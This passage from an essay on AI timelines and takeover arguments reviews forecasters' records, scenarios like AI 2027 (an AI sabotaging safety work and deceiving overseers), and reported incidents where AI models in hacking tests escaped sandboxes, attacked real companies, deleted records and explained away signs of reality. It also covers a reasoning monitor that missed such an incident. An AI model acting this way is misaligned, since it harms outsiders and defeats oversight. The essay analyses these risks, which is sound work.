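A percentage of correct forecasts also treats easy and difficult ones alike, so anyone can raise a score by predicting that computers will get lighter. Neither batch includes the forecast that matters most here, human-level AI by 2029. The outside assessments are a reason to suspect that Kurzweil expects new technology to spread too fast, but they are little help in judging when a laboratory might first build it. When he chose 2029, most experts thought it absurdly early. It now falls in the middle of the dates that prominent people in the field are giving.

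### Brooks and "no earlier than"

Rodney Brooks has given dates for his skeptical forecasts more often than any other critic. He directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), he described the mistakes he thought led people to expect too much too soon.

One mistake is to confuse performance with competence. When a person correctly says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee, we assume that the person also knows roughly how big a Frisbee is and whether anyone can eat it. A program that produced the same caption in 2017 had no such knowledge. A more recent example is the experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran and misread at Epoch AI. We would expect a person who could run the experiment so fluently to notice that its settings had caused the missing answers, but GPT-6 Astra did not.

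Another mistake, which bears directly on Kurzweil, is to assume that exponential growth will continue. The storage on a $400 iPod doubled roughly every year until it reached 160 gigabytes in 2007. Ten more doublings would have given 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256. The doubling stopped because customers already had room for all their music and more storage was no longer profitable, not because engineers had hit a physical limit.

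Brooks also warned that people underestimate how long it takes to deploy a technology that already works. On 1 January 2018 he published a table of forecasts for self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. He worded most of them as "no earlier than" a given year, a few as "by" a given year, and some as "not in my lifetime", by which he means not before 2050.

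In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judges that his 2018 forecasts have held up pretty well but were a little too optimistic overall. In a summer update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he settles seven more of them ahead of time. He had predicted that electric cars would not reach 30 per cent of American sales before 2027, and in 2025 their share was below 8.5 per cent. He had also predicted that no robot able to help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, would be available before 2028, and he has yet to see one that reliably manages even a single task.

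The form of these forecasts favours Brooks, since someone who had written "no earlier than 2500" beside every item would have a perfect score so far. His record still has some value because other people, including company heads with far more engineers than he had, were promising much earlier dates at the time, and on most of these items he was right and they were wrong.

Brooks's marking involves as much judgement as Kurzweil's. In 2018 he said that before 2032 no driverless taxi service would let passengers choose where to get in and out, even in part of one American city. Waymo appears to have offered this for several years. Brooks puts such cases in a category he calls "hemming and hawing". He argues that companies had promised cars that drive themselves, whereas Waymo has staff who can look through a car's cameras and tell it what to do. The distinction is real. In December 2025 a power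 cut in San Francisco darkened the traffic lights, and Waymo's cars blocked junctions while they waited for human advice. But most passengers would say that what he forecast for 2032 or later has already happened.

Brooks also grades himself generously on language models. He had forecast that a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would arrive no earlier than 2023 and by 2027. He counts language models as that thing, though he admits that he had no idea what it would be and was lucky with the date. A strict grader would not count them, because language models are themselves deep learning.

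In a forecast that is still open, Brooks expects no AI system "with an ongoing existence" at the level of a mouse before 2030, meaning a system for which no day merely repeats another. Such a system would need the continuous learning that Dengel and others say AI lacks. Brooks expects a robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog no earlier than 2048. In his newer forecasts, for the decade to 2036, he expects robot hands to remain "pathetic" compared with human ones. If he is right about the hands, machines will not be doing every job by then, however good they are at mathematics.

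### Todd's counter-evidence

Todd reached the opposite conclusion in October 2026 after grading forecasts from the previous eighteen months, including his own. Some of the forecasts came from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he had joined in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
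| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that AI assists, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted would happen in six months tended to happen in six to eighteen.

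He blames part of his own error on treating exponential growth as linear. Suppose a score has risen from 2 to 4 per cent in half a year. A forecaster who adds two points every half-year will predict 12 per cent two years later, but if the score keeps doubling, it will reach 64 per cent. Such growth looks negligible for most of its course, which is presumably why so many people dismissed the early scores.

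Scoring forecasts for the end of 2026 in October catches more of those that were too slow, because they can be proved wrong at any time, while those that were too fast cannot be proved wrong until the year is over. Todd does not correct for this bias. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies looks likely to prove too high, but it was not yet due. Still, the biggest misses in his table are far too large for this bias to explain. Developers also aim at benchmarks, so scores tend to rise faster than usefulness does.

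Todd had given a 7 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. If the Navier–Stokes solution stands, that single surprise would prove little, because events with a 7 per cent chance happen about one time in fourteen, but it should shift some trust towards anyone who had thought the result likely. The evidence would favour a forecaster who had said 50 per cent over Todd by a factor of about seven. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had predicted such progress in July 2025, and the critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

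Brooks and Todd can both be right because they assessed different things. Nearly everything on Brooks's list depends on hardware that works among people, and on customers, regulators and factories. Todd's list is mostly about what software can do on a computer and how much people pay for it. The lists overlap only on the wider economy, and there Brooks and Todd agree. Todd had expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there has been none. Together, their records suggest that machines are likely to surpass people at thinking earlier, and perhaps much earlier, than at physical work.

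### Dates given in late 2026

By the end of 2026 several well-known forecasters had moved their dates closer, some by years. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027". In August, the most bullish of them had put even odds on a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029. In November, all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, announced a similar change of mind that month in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away.

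| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | "Minimal AGI" | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that a company would choose over the best human research team | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Demis Hassabis, co-founder of DeepMind | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
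| Ege Erdil, AI researcher | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Some of this disagreement is only about the definition of AGI. Legg's "minimal AGI" has to do the mental work that people can typically do, so it could arrive in 2027 even if full automation doesn't come until 2040, as Erdil expects. Hassabis sets a much higher bar. One test he has proposed is whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, as Einstein did.

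Patel and Erdil, however, do disagree. In a debate on Patel's podcast in late November, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Patel expects AI to match those experts within about four years.

The number of people now naming dates before 2030 is weaker evidence than it may seem. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports experts saying that superintelligence may come as soon as 2027. Patel changed forecast largely because of AI's success in mathematics, and Lifland and colleagues changed theirs because of METR's estimate for Anthropic. When many people change their minds after the same two or three events, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the events themselves. If METR's estimate turns out to be too high, everyone in Lifland's group will have been wrong for the same reason.

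Past errors also don't show which way to adjust current forecasts. Simon's generation expected AI decades too early, but the researchers' 2016 forecasts for essays and mathematics were too late, so adding years to correct for the earlier mistake would have made them less accurate. The errors have changed direction at least once and could do so again, particularly if progress in software runs into the practical obstacles that Brooks knows from robotics.

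Recent records give some idea of how much margin to allow. Todd's rule for company leaders is that things may take up to three times as long as they say. Applying it to Hassabis's two to three years gives a range from 2028 to 2035. The rule was based on claims about six months ahead, so this extends it a long way, but it is a fairer use of the evidence than repeating his date or dismissing it as salesmanship. The surveys cannot narrow the range, because a change of wording shifts their answers by seventy years. They do show that in 2023 a large minority of the people who build these systems gave early dates almost no chance.

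Legg's forecasting record will soon be the easiest to judge. By 2011 he was predicting human-level AI around 2028, and he has hardly changed that date since, even in years when it seemed eccentric. His current forecast falls due on 1 January 2028. To avoid a dispute like the one over Kurzweil's translating telephones, he would need to say beforehand exactly which tasks a minimal AGI has to do, and how reliably.

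## Arguments that machines could displace people or take control

Legg, Hassabis and the others predicted when machines will gain certain abilities, not what will happen to people afterwards. There are four different arguments about that. Machines might succeed humanity as its heirs. People might merge with machines and so never face a rival. People might hand over one decision after another until they could no longer take them back. Or a superintelligence with the wrong goals might seize power. Each outcome requires different technology, so a predicted date for one doesn't apply to the others.

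### Machines as heirs

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought people should welcome their replacements. He called intelligent robots "mind children", humanity's next generation in a new form. Brödner (2001), in *Das Evangelium des robo sapiens* ("The gospel of robo sapiens"), summarises the timetable in one of Moravec's books. A new generation of general-purpose robots would appear every ten years, starting at the level of a lizard in 2010 and reaching the human level in 2040. Robots would then run automated factories that built more robots. Competition between the factories would end capitalism, and people would live in comfortable idleness. Some robots would leave for space, and their descendants would eventually do without bodies.

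Brödner dismissed this as science fiction presented as science, and said it lacked a plausible account of how one stage would lead to the next. The timetable has also proved too optimistic. Moravec expected robots at about the level of a mouse by 2020, but Brooks does not expect them before 2030. Meanwhile, machines without bodies have learned to prove theorems.

The idea that AI should succeed humanity is a value judgement as well as a forecast. Wolfgang Ertel, who teaches AI at a university of applied sciences in southern Germany, points out that there will presumably be no humans in 66 million years. He thinks it would be a shame to leave no legacy, and that AI would make a good one because it could spread through the universe by radio. But a successor has to carry on something that matters. Bostrom has imagined a future full of technological marvels with no conscious being left to enjoy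 them, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. Nobody knows whether AI systems can be conscious, so anyone who welcomes succession risks welcoming a future like that.

### Merging, and Bill Joy's warning

Kurzweil opened his 1999 book by predicting that within a century people would no longer be the most intelligent beings on Earth. He does not see this as a defeat, because he expects people to merge with the machines that surpass them. Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, read the book before publication and was alarmed. In April 2000 he published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in the magazine *Wired*.

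Joy accepted most of what Kurzweil and Moravec predicted but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology shared a danger because they could all copy themselves. One that escaped could become millions, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also doubted that people who moved their minds into machines would still be themselves, or even human. He saw giving up development of the most dangerous technologies as the only realistic course.

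Brödner thought this an overblown panic about visions that would not come true for a long time. He also agreed with Kurzweil that no moratorium had ever stopped the growth of knowledge. They were right, but moratoriums have delayed it. In 1974 molecular biologists agreed to halt certain gene-splicing experiments, and they resumed them the following year under safety rules.

The argument that merging with AI would protect people has a timing problem. Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029 but high-capacity links to the brain only in the 2030s, so AI would be separate from people for some years. If it improved itself quickly in that time, the links would come too late to protect anyone.

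Merging with machines might not keep people in charge even if it came on time. On Kurzweil's figures, by 2045 the machine part of a person's mind would have millions of times the capacity of the biological part, so whoever trained the machine part would have shaped nearly all of that person's thinking. Kurzweil could answer that the biological part can set the goals without doing most of the computing. That might be true, but the biological part could still lose control of the machine part, as a cabinet can lose control of its civil service. Merging would also not protect people who refused the technology or could not afford it.

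### Handing over decisions

Joy had been struck by a passage that Kurzweil quoted in his book. It predicted that people would gradually come to depend so heavily on machines that they would have to accept all their decisions, because turning the machines off would be suicide. Its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose letter bombs had killed three people. Joy abhorred the crimes but thought the argument deserved an answer.

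Mainzer starts from a milder version of the same observation, arguing that people rely more and more on algorithms because they could not otherwise cope with the complexity of their own infrastructure. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo (2018) describes the economic side of the change, in which machines go from being tools or goods to taking part in economic decisions.

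Share trading is one example. Ulrich Horst, a professor of financial mathematics in Berlin, told Lenzen that trading algorithms complete deals in fractions of a second, faster than anyone could press a button. Because their programmers think alike, the algorithms sometimes all do the same thing at once, and prices can then collapse for no visible reason. During one such "flash crash", on 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes. An automatic rule helped to end it by pausing trading in one key contract for five seconds, so people were in control only through a rule they had written beforehand.

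When Lenzen asked Helge Ritter whether people were giving up power by accident, Ritter replied that people also depend on electricity and mostly consider it a blessing. Dependence is not the same as loss of control, but algorithms, unlike power stations, can advise people on how to vote or whom to hire. Mainzer told Lenzen that people must keep control of the algorithms "before the development blows up in our faces".

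He went further in *Human and machine*, a debate on a web page of the chemical company BASF. He takes poker as a prototype for decisions with incomplete information. Since AI can beat any poker expert, he expects similar algorithms in business and politics sooner or later. They could help with complex contracts, he argues, but should not replace people. Large amounts of data already reveal what particular groups think, so he considers government by "perfect populism" technically imaginable. He takes this threat to democracy seriously, though some would call it science fiction, and concludes that AI systems must "remain our servants".

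Mainzer recommends causal learning partly so that people can settle who is responsible when a self-driving car or a medical program does harm. Wolfgang Wahlster, then head of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, proposed a stricter rule in a 2015 interview with the magazine Computerwoche. If a control system at a nuclear power station recommends an emergency shutdown, he said, the operator must be able to ask why. An operator who cannot understand the explanation at all should not follow the recommendation.

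Wahlster's rule, that the operator decides whenever the explanation is too difficult, puts an organisation at a greater disadvantage as machines improve. If a system makes the right decision 99 per cent of the time and the operator 90 per cent, an organisation that follows the rule could make up to ten times as many mistakes in those cases as one that trusts the system. It would also work more slowly. Its competitors would therefore have good reasons to drop the rule.

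*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends this reasoning to whole societies and argues that people could lose power even if no machine is hostile. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Once machines can fill those roles, the incentive to serve people weakens, much as governments funded by oil revenue can often ignore their taxpayers. People who lose their economic role also lose influence over the laws that might have protected them.

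Kulveit and colleagues expect owners who slow their AI systems down to lose out to competitors, so owning the machines and being able to instruct them might not be enough to protect human interests. A warning from an honest AI adviser would not change this, but a law could, because it binds every competitor at once, as trading pauses do. People have to pass such laws while governments still depend on people. They could still do so at the end of 2025, when AI assisted in less than 6 per cent of work tasks.

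### Seizing power

Takeover is the only one of the four outcomes that requires machines to act against people's wishes. The main sources for the argument are Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) and a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Their arguments differ in detail but share roughly these premises:

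1. People will be able to build machines that carry out long plans and surpass the best humans at skills that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion and weapons design.
2. Companies and governments will have strong reasons to build and use them.
3. Developers will find it hard to give these machines the intended goals, and machines with the wrong goals will look good enough to use.
4. Some machines with the wrong goals will seek power, because power helps with almost any goal.
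5. People will fail to stop them.

AI has advanced most in mathematics and programming. It is still weak at long plans, as the agents that tried open-ended research in 2026 gave up their most ambitious aims within hours. This is a reason to expect delay, but it does not show that machines will never carry out such plans.

The premise about incentives has the best support. Vinge argued that every advance in automation gives someone an advantage, which describes the present race between companies well. An assistant that needs less supervision is worth more to its buyer, so the incentive to automate further remains even if AI research aims only to assist people where that makes sense, as Wahlster thought.

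Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. A chess program, for instance, could use all its skill to lose as fast as possible. A brilliant machine could therefore have terrible goals, though this doesn't show that one is likely to. The argument that it is likely rests on training, which rewards whatever evaluators approve of. Fable 5, for example, repeated training runs and kept the luckiest results, pursuing a good score instead of a good method. On the other side, language models have learned a great deal about human values from text, and developers can correct the faults they notice. Whether machines end up with terrible goals depends on how many faults developers miss.

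Russell's remedy is to build machines that are unsure what people want, an idea he and his colleagues analysed in 2017. In a small example, a robot thinks its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the owner stops only bad plans, the average is 6, so the robot does best by waiting and not disabling its off switch. If the owner misjudges a share e of plans, waiting is worth 6 − 10e. This falls below 2 when e exceeds 40 per cent, and the robot then does better by ignoring its owner. A robot that is certain of its goal gains nothing by waiting, even for a perfect owner. No one has a reliable method of training the right kind of uncertainty into a large network.

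**Power-seeking.** Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even if nobody gave it an instinct for survival. This reasoning applies much less to a machine that works on one short task and then stops than to one that plans far ahead and pursues its goal without limit. Bostrom added that a clever machine with bad goals would behave well until it was strong enough to win. Critics can fairly complain that good behaviour then counts for very little as evidence, so researchers would need to examine what happens inside the machine.

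A takeover also requires machines to overcome human resistance. People start with control of the power stations, the armies and the off switches, and they would have other AI systems to help them. A single machine slightly cleverer than its makers would probably lose, so this premise requires a large advantage in ability, a very large number of machines, or people who have already handed over much of what they would use to resist.

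Carlsmith broke his version into six steps and estimated the chance of each by 2070, assuming the earlier ones held. His estimates were 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 per cent, which multiply to about 5 per cent. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. The first two steps, that people can build such machines and will have strong incentives to, look much more likely now than in 2021. Setting both to 100 per cent gives about 10 per cent overall. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about goals and resistance, and faster progress in mathematics has little bearing on either.

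### An unpredictable world

*Limits of the Technological Singularity*, a 2020 conference paper, disputes the assumption that much more intelligence brings much more power. It treats intelligence mainly as the ability to predict the future and plan for it, and argues that chaos keeps this ability within narrow limits. In a chaotic system, tiny errors in measuring the starting state grow until the forecast is useless.

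Its simplest example is an object whose position each second is found by squaring its previous position and subtracting 1.9. Someone who measures the starting point to within a ten-billionth of a metre can predict the motion for 49 seconds. A measurement a million times finer extends this to only 74 seconds, because each tenfold gain in precision adds about four seconds. Even a measurement precise to the smallest length that physics allows would give a forecast only about three times as long as the first.

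The paper finds diminishing returns in chess too. The program Stockfish was about as likely to choose a top move after examining 2²³ positions as after 2³⁰, which is 128 times as many. The paper also argues that neural networks soon stop improving with more data or more layers. That claim is now outdated, because language models have kept improving steadily as they have grown larger.

The limits on prediction count against any scenario in which a superintelligence foresees everything its opponents will do, but to win, it only has to play better than they do. The paper itself accepts that a chess player who finds a better move just 5 per cent of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70 per cent of games. Planners can also manage without long forecasts by correcting course as they go, just as an engineer can build a dam without predicting next month's rain.

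The paper concludes that people could compete intellectually with autonomous machines by using non-autonomous ones as tools. That may work if the tools are nearly as capable as the autonomous machines and people act quickly enough on the tools' warnings.

### What would have to come first

| Claim | What it requires | Does it need superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Succession | Robots that can run mines, factories and power stations without people | No, but it needs human-level physical skill |
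| Merger | Brain interfaces far beyond today's | No |
| Handover | AI that is cheaper than people and good enough at most decisions | No |
| Takeover | AI that can defeat everyone who resists it | Probably, unless very many human-level copies act together |

People could hand control to machines before machines match them in every skill, and the handover would have no single date. It would also make a takeover easier, because an AI system that already ran a country's banks, networks and weapons could seize power with much less ability than one confined to a laboratory. Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive are therefore a poor guide to how much time people have to decide which powers to keep.

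### Bundy, Wahlster and narrow AI

Alan Bundy, a professor of automated reasoning at Edinburgh, argued against Mainzer on the BASF page that intelligent machines were extremely far from taking over the world. He said that a program that mastered a complex game could do only that one thing, and that a self-driving car would never consider whether its behaviour was safe. He wrote that the real danger comes from "overrating stupid machines", as when doctors rely too heavily on AI for a diagnosis.

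The argument about games no longer holds because it depended on AI being narrow, and a single model can now write programs, prove theorems and learn unfamiliar games. Bundy's point about stepping back still holds in part. For example, GPT-6 Astra misread its own experiment at Epoch AI and failed to check what it was doing.

Bundy's warning against overrating machines has become more relevant, because fluent answers make their weaknesses harder to see. He expected such mistakes to threaten individuals rather than humanity as a whole. That seems right when one doctor misuses one program, but it is less convincing if millions of people consult copies of the same model, because the copies' mistakes would coincide, as those of Horst's trading algorithms do.

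Wahlster told Computerwoche that the idea of AI becoming independent and threatening humanity was science fiction. He saw no superintelligence building up, called the excitement over machine learning a bubble, and put AI's everyday abilities below those of a preschool child. He said no system of the time could teach a child to ride a bicycle. Today's chatbots can explain to a parent how to do it, but household robots are still far from being able to run alongside and hold the saddle. His comparison is out of date as evidence that machines won't displace desk workers, though much of it still holds for physical work.

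Brödner raised a different objection in 2001, that computers might turn speech into text but would not understand its meaning. This may matter for whether machines could be worthy heirs, but it matters less for whether they could take control, since a program that breaks into a bank's network is dangerous whether or not it understands money.

### *AI 2027*

The best-known attempt to put dates on a takeover is a story. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The "race" ending of AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* goes like this:

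| Date in the story | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2027 | "OpenBrain", an invented American company, automates programming with 200,000 copies of its model Agent-3 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 surpasses every human at AI research, and staff find signs that it is sabotaging safety work |
| October 2027 | A committee votes 6–4 to keep using it, because a Chinese rival is two months behind |
| November and December 2027 | Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests, and officials come to rely on Agent-5's advice |
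| 2028 | AI-run industrial zones produce a million robots a month by the end of the year |
| 2029 | The American and Chinese AIs arrange a joint successor, which people take for a peace agreement |
| Mid-2030 | The successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons |

People lose control in December 2027, two and a half years before the killing, mostly by handing it over. Agent-5 could attempt a coup then, but people might still be able to shut it down, so it makes itself useful and waits. The story combines the handover argument with the takeover argument. In the other ending, the same committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers cut the links between copies of Agent-4, catch them telling contradictory lies and shut them down. A small group of executives and officials ends up controlling an obedient superintelligence, which the AI Futures Project points out is itself a danger.

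Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, found the story vivid and compared its flourishes to a thriller's. Vivid details can make a long chain of events seem more likely than it is. If each of the seven steps in the table had an 80 per cent chance given the steps before it, the chance of all seven happening would be about 21 per cent. This figure is not the overall risk of a takeover, because other chains of events could also lead to one.

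*My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes two bottlenecks that sceptics stress. A shortage of computing power could slow AI research, while regulations and the time needed to build factories could slow automation. Delays in building factories would postpone the scenario's robots and the killing that depends on them, but people could lose control of decisions even without robots.

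The original forecasting model also had a mathematical weakness. It gave considerable weight to a curve on which each doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete takes 10 per cent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many fit into 45 months. Ten doublings take about 29 months and twenty take about 40, so raising the task length required for automated programming a thousandfold, from ten doublings to twenty, delays the forecast by less than a year. With a constant doubling time, the delay would be nearly four years. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that people strongly disagree about the shape of this curve, and that nobody knows what task length would amount to automated programming. They now also extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers and from AI companies' revenue.

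The forecast dates have moved both earlier and later. When the story came out, its writers thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but their median forecasts, according to the AI Futures Project, ranged from 2028 to 2035. The medians were later because the rest of the probability was spread over many later years. At the turn of 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they had moved their forecast for superintelligence to 2034. The AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that such articles contained substantial errors, although Kokotajlo had said that things were going somewhat slower than in the story.

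| Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | A company would sooner lose all its human programmers than its AI ones | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65 per cent chance before 2028 (Lifland and colleagues) |

The April figure comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Two months earlier, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found that measurable progress was about 65 per cent as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario, which they later revised to about 75 per cent. Then METR published its estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. By Lifland and colleagues' calculation, AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the scenario. Even their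 most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, had given a speedup that large so soon less than a 4 per cent chance.

AI's measured abilities were behind the story's schedule, but its effect on research was ahead of it. Either AI at a given level of ability speeds up research more than the authors had assumed, or METR's estimate is too high. The authors took the estimate seriously enough to call for an industry-wide pause.

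In the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, OpenBrain had a clear lead in America. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives it two American rivals only one month behind. A committee that voted to slow down would therefore have less time to examine a suspect model before a competitor overtook OpenBrain.

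## Tests and incidents that bear on human control

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. According to Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos, an OpenAI test agent had reached the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of its own hacking tests and found that its Claude models had also broken into outside systems. These laboratory tests therefore affected outsiders who had no part in them.

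### Four break-ins by Claude models

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents on 30 July. Anthropic found a fourth in August, in records that its first search had missed. All four happened during exercises in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions described a fictional target and stated that the model had no internet access, but did not list the systems it was allowed to attack. The model did have internet access, because of a mistake in the set-up.

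| Model | What it did outside the exercise | How it treated signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public repository, then used credentials leaked by one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a security company's database | Mostly explained them away |
| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' systems after its own target had shut down | Decided that the internet was a replica, but later recognised a real company and stopped |
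| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data in bulk and deleted records | Accepted that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| An early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |

In July Anthropic described the first three cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Anthropic now considers the behaviour misaligned because the models read the evidence in whatever way let them continue and were willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task.

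The case for biased reasoning is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly described the evidence as real at only 1 per cent of its steps. The model could therefore recognise a real system, but stopped doing so once it was committed to a plan.

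The researchers also replayed the incident from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the software, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model wrote that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of these replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45 per cent, much as before. It gave up its original route every time only when it was explicitly told that the system was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22 per cent of replays.

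The internal research model stopped by itself, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, it stopped within ten steps only 5.5 per cent of the time. If every further ten steps brought an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, it would have stopped within a hundred steps about 43 per cent of the time. If its decisions were all alike, it might never have stopped. When researchers made a simple change to the instructions, offering the model a way to abandon a broken task without penalty, it always took that option within four steps of finding that its target had shut down.

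Anthropic found no attempt by the models in any of the four cases to hide what they had done, evade oversight or pursue a goal beyond the exercise. This finding is firmer for the models' actions than for their stated beliefs. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of its answers to follow-up questions, but in 27 per cent when the researchers described the question as a private note. Tools that interpret the model's internal activity also gave some signs that it doubted its own account, though Anthropic treats these as weak evidence because the tools can produce false readings.

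Anthropic tested an automatic monitor that reads models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because, based on the model's reasoning, it treated everything as simulated. Other safeguards, which Anthropic had switched off for the tests, would probably have blocked the attack.

### What the break-ins say about takeover

Chirag Mehta, an analyst quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, mocked the July disclosure as a boast about Claude's capabilities. The article also points out that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's models would have hacked anyone without prompting. This is an important limit on the evidence, since none of these models launched a cyberattack in response to a harmless request. The September assessment looks less like marketing, because in it Anthropic replaced a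 flattering explanation with a damaging one.

McKerchar concludes in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that ordinary security practice still decides the outcome. Anthropic agrees that properly isolating the exercises would have prevented its incidents. But a company that relies on isolation needs it to work every time, and the model's behavior when isolation fails is what bears on human control.

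Other developers' models have failed in similar ways. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. Both developers confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a further case, in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute had given the model internet access deliberately, not through a misconfiguration. The failures are therefore unlikely to stem from one company's training or one badly built exercise.

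The incidents most clearly support one premise of the argument for takeover, that developers find it hard to give machines the intended goals and may use the machines anyway. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Mythos 5 also showed power-seeking on a small scale when it looked for money and used other people's credentials as means to its end. However, it did so only for the exercise, and nothing suggests that it would have kept either for later. The incidents provide almost no evidence about whether people could stop a superintelligence. One software repository removed the malicious package within an hour, but a system capable of a takeover would presumably be harder to notice.

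The incidents also do not show how often models fail. Anthropic eventually scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, but most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the model had no comparable opportunity in them. To estimate a rate, researchers have to create the opportunity on purpose. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 exercise, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models acted only after writing, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated.

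### Sandbox tests and suspicious models

Another laboratory test measures how often models reach beyond a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and counted the scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside. Help Net Security reported the results in November 2026 in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

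| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39 per cent is large, and Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. But a rate of 3.1 per cent would still matter in a model that worked unsupervised at scale. If such scenarios were independent, the chance of at least one breach across a hundred of them would be about 96 per cent.

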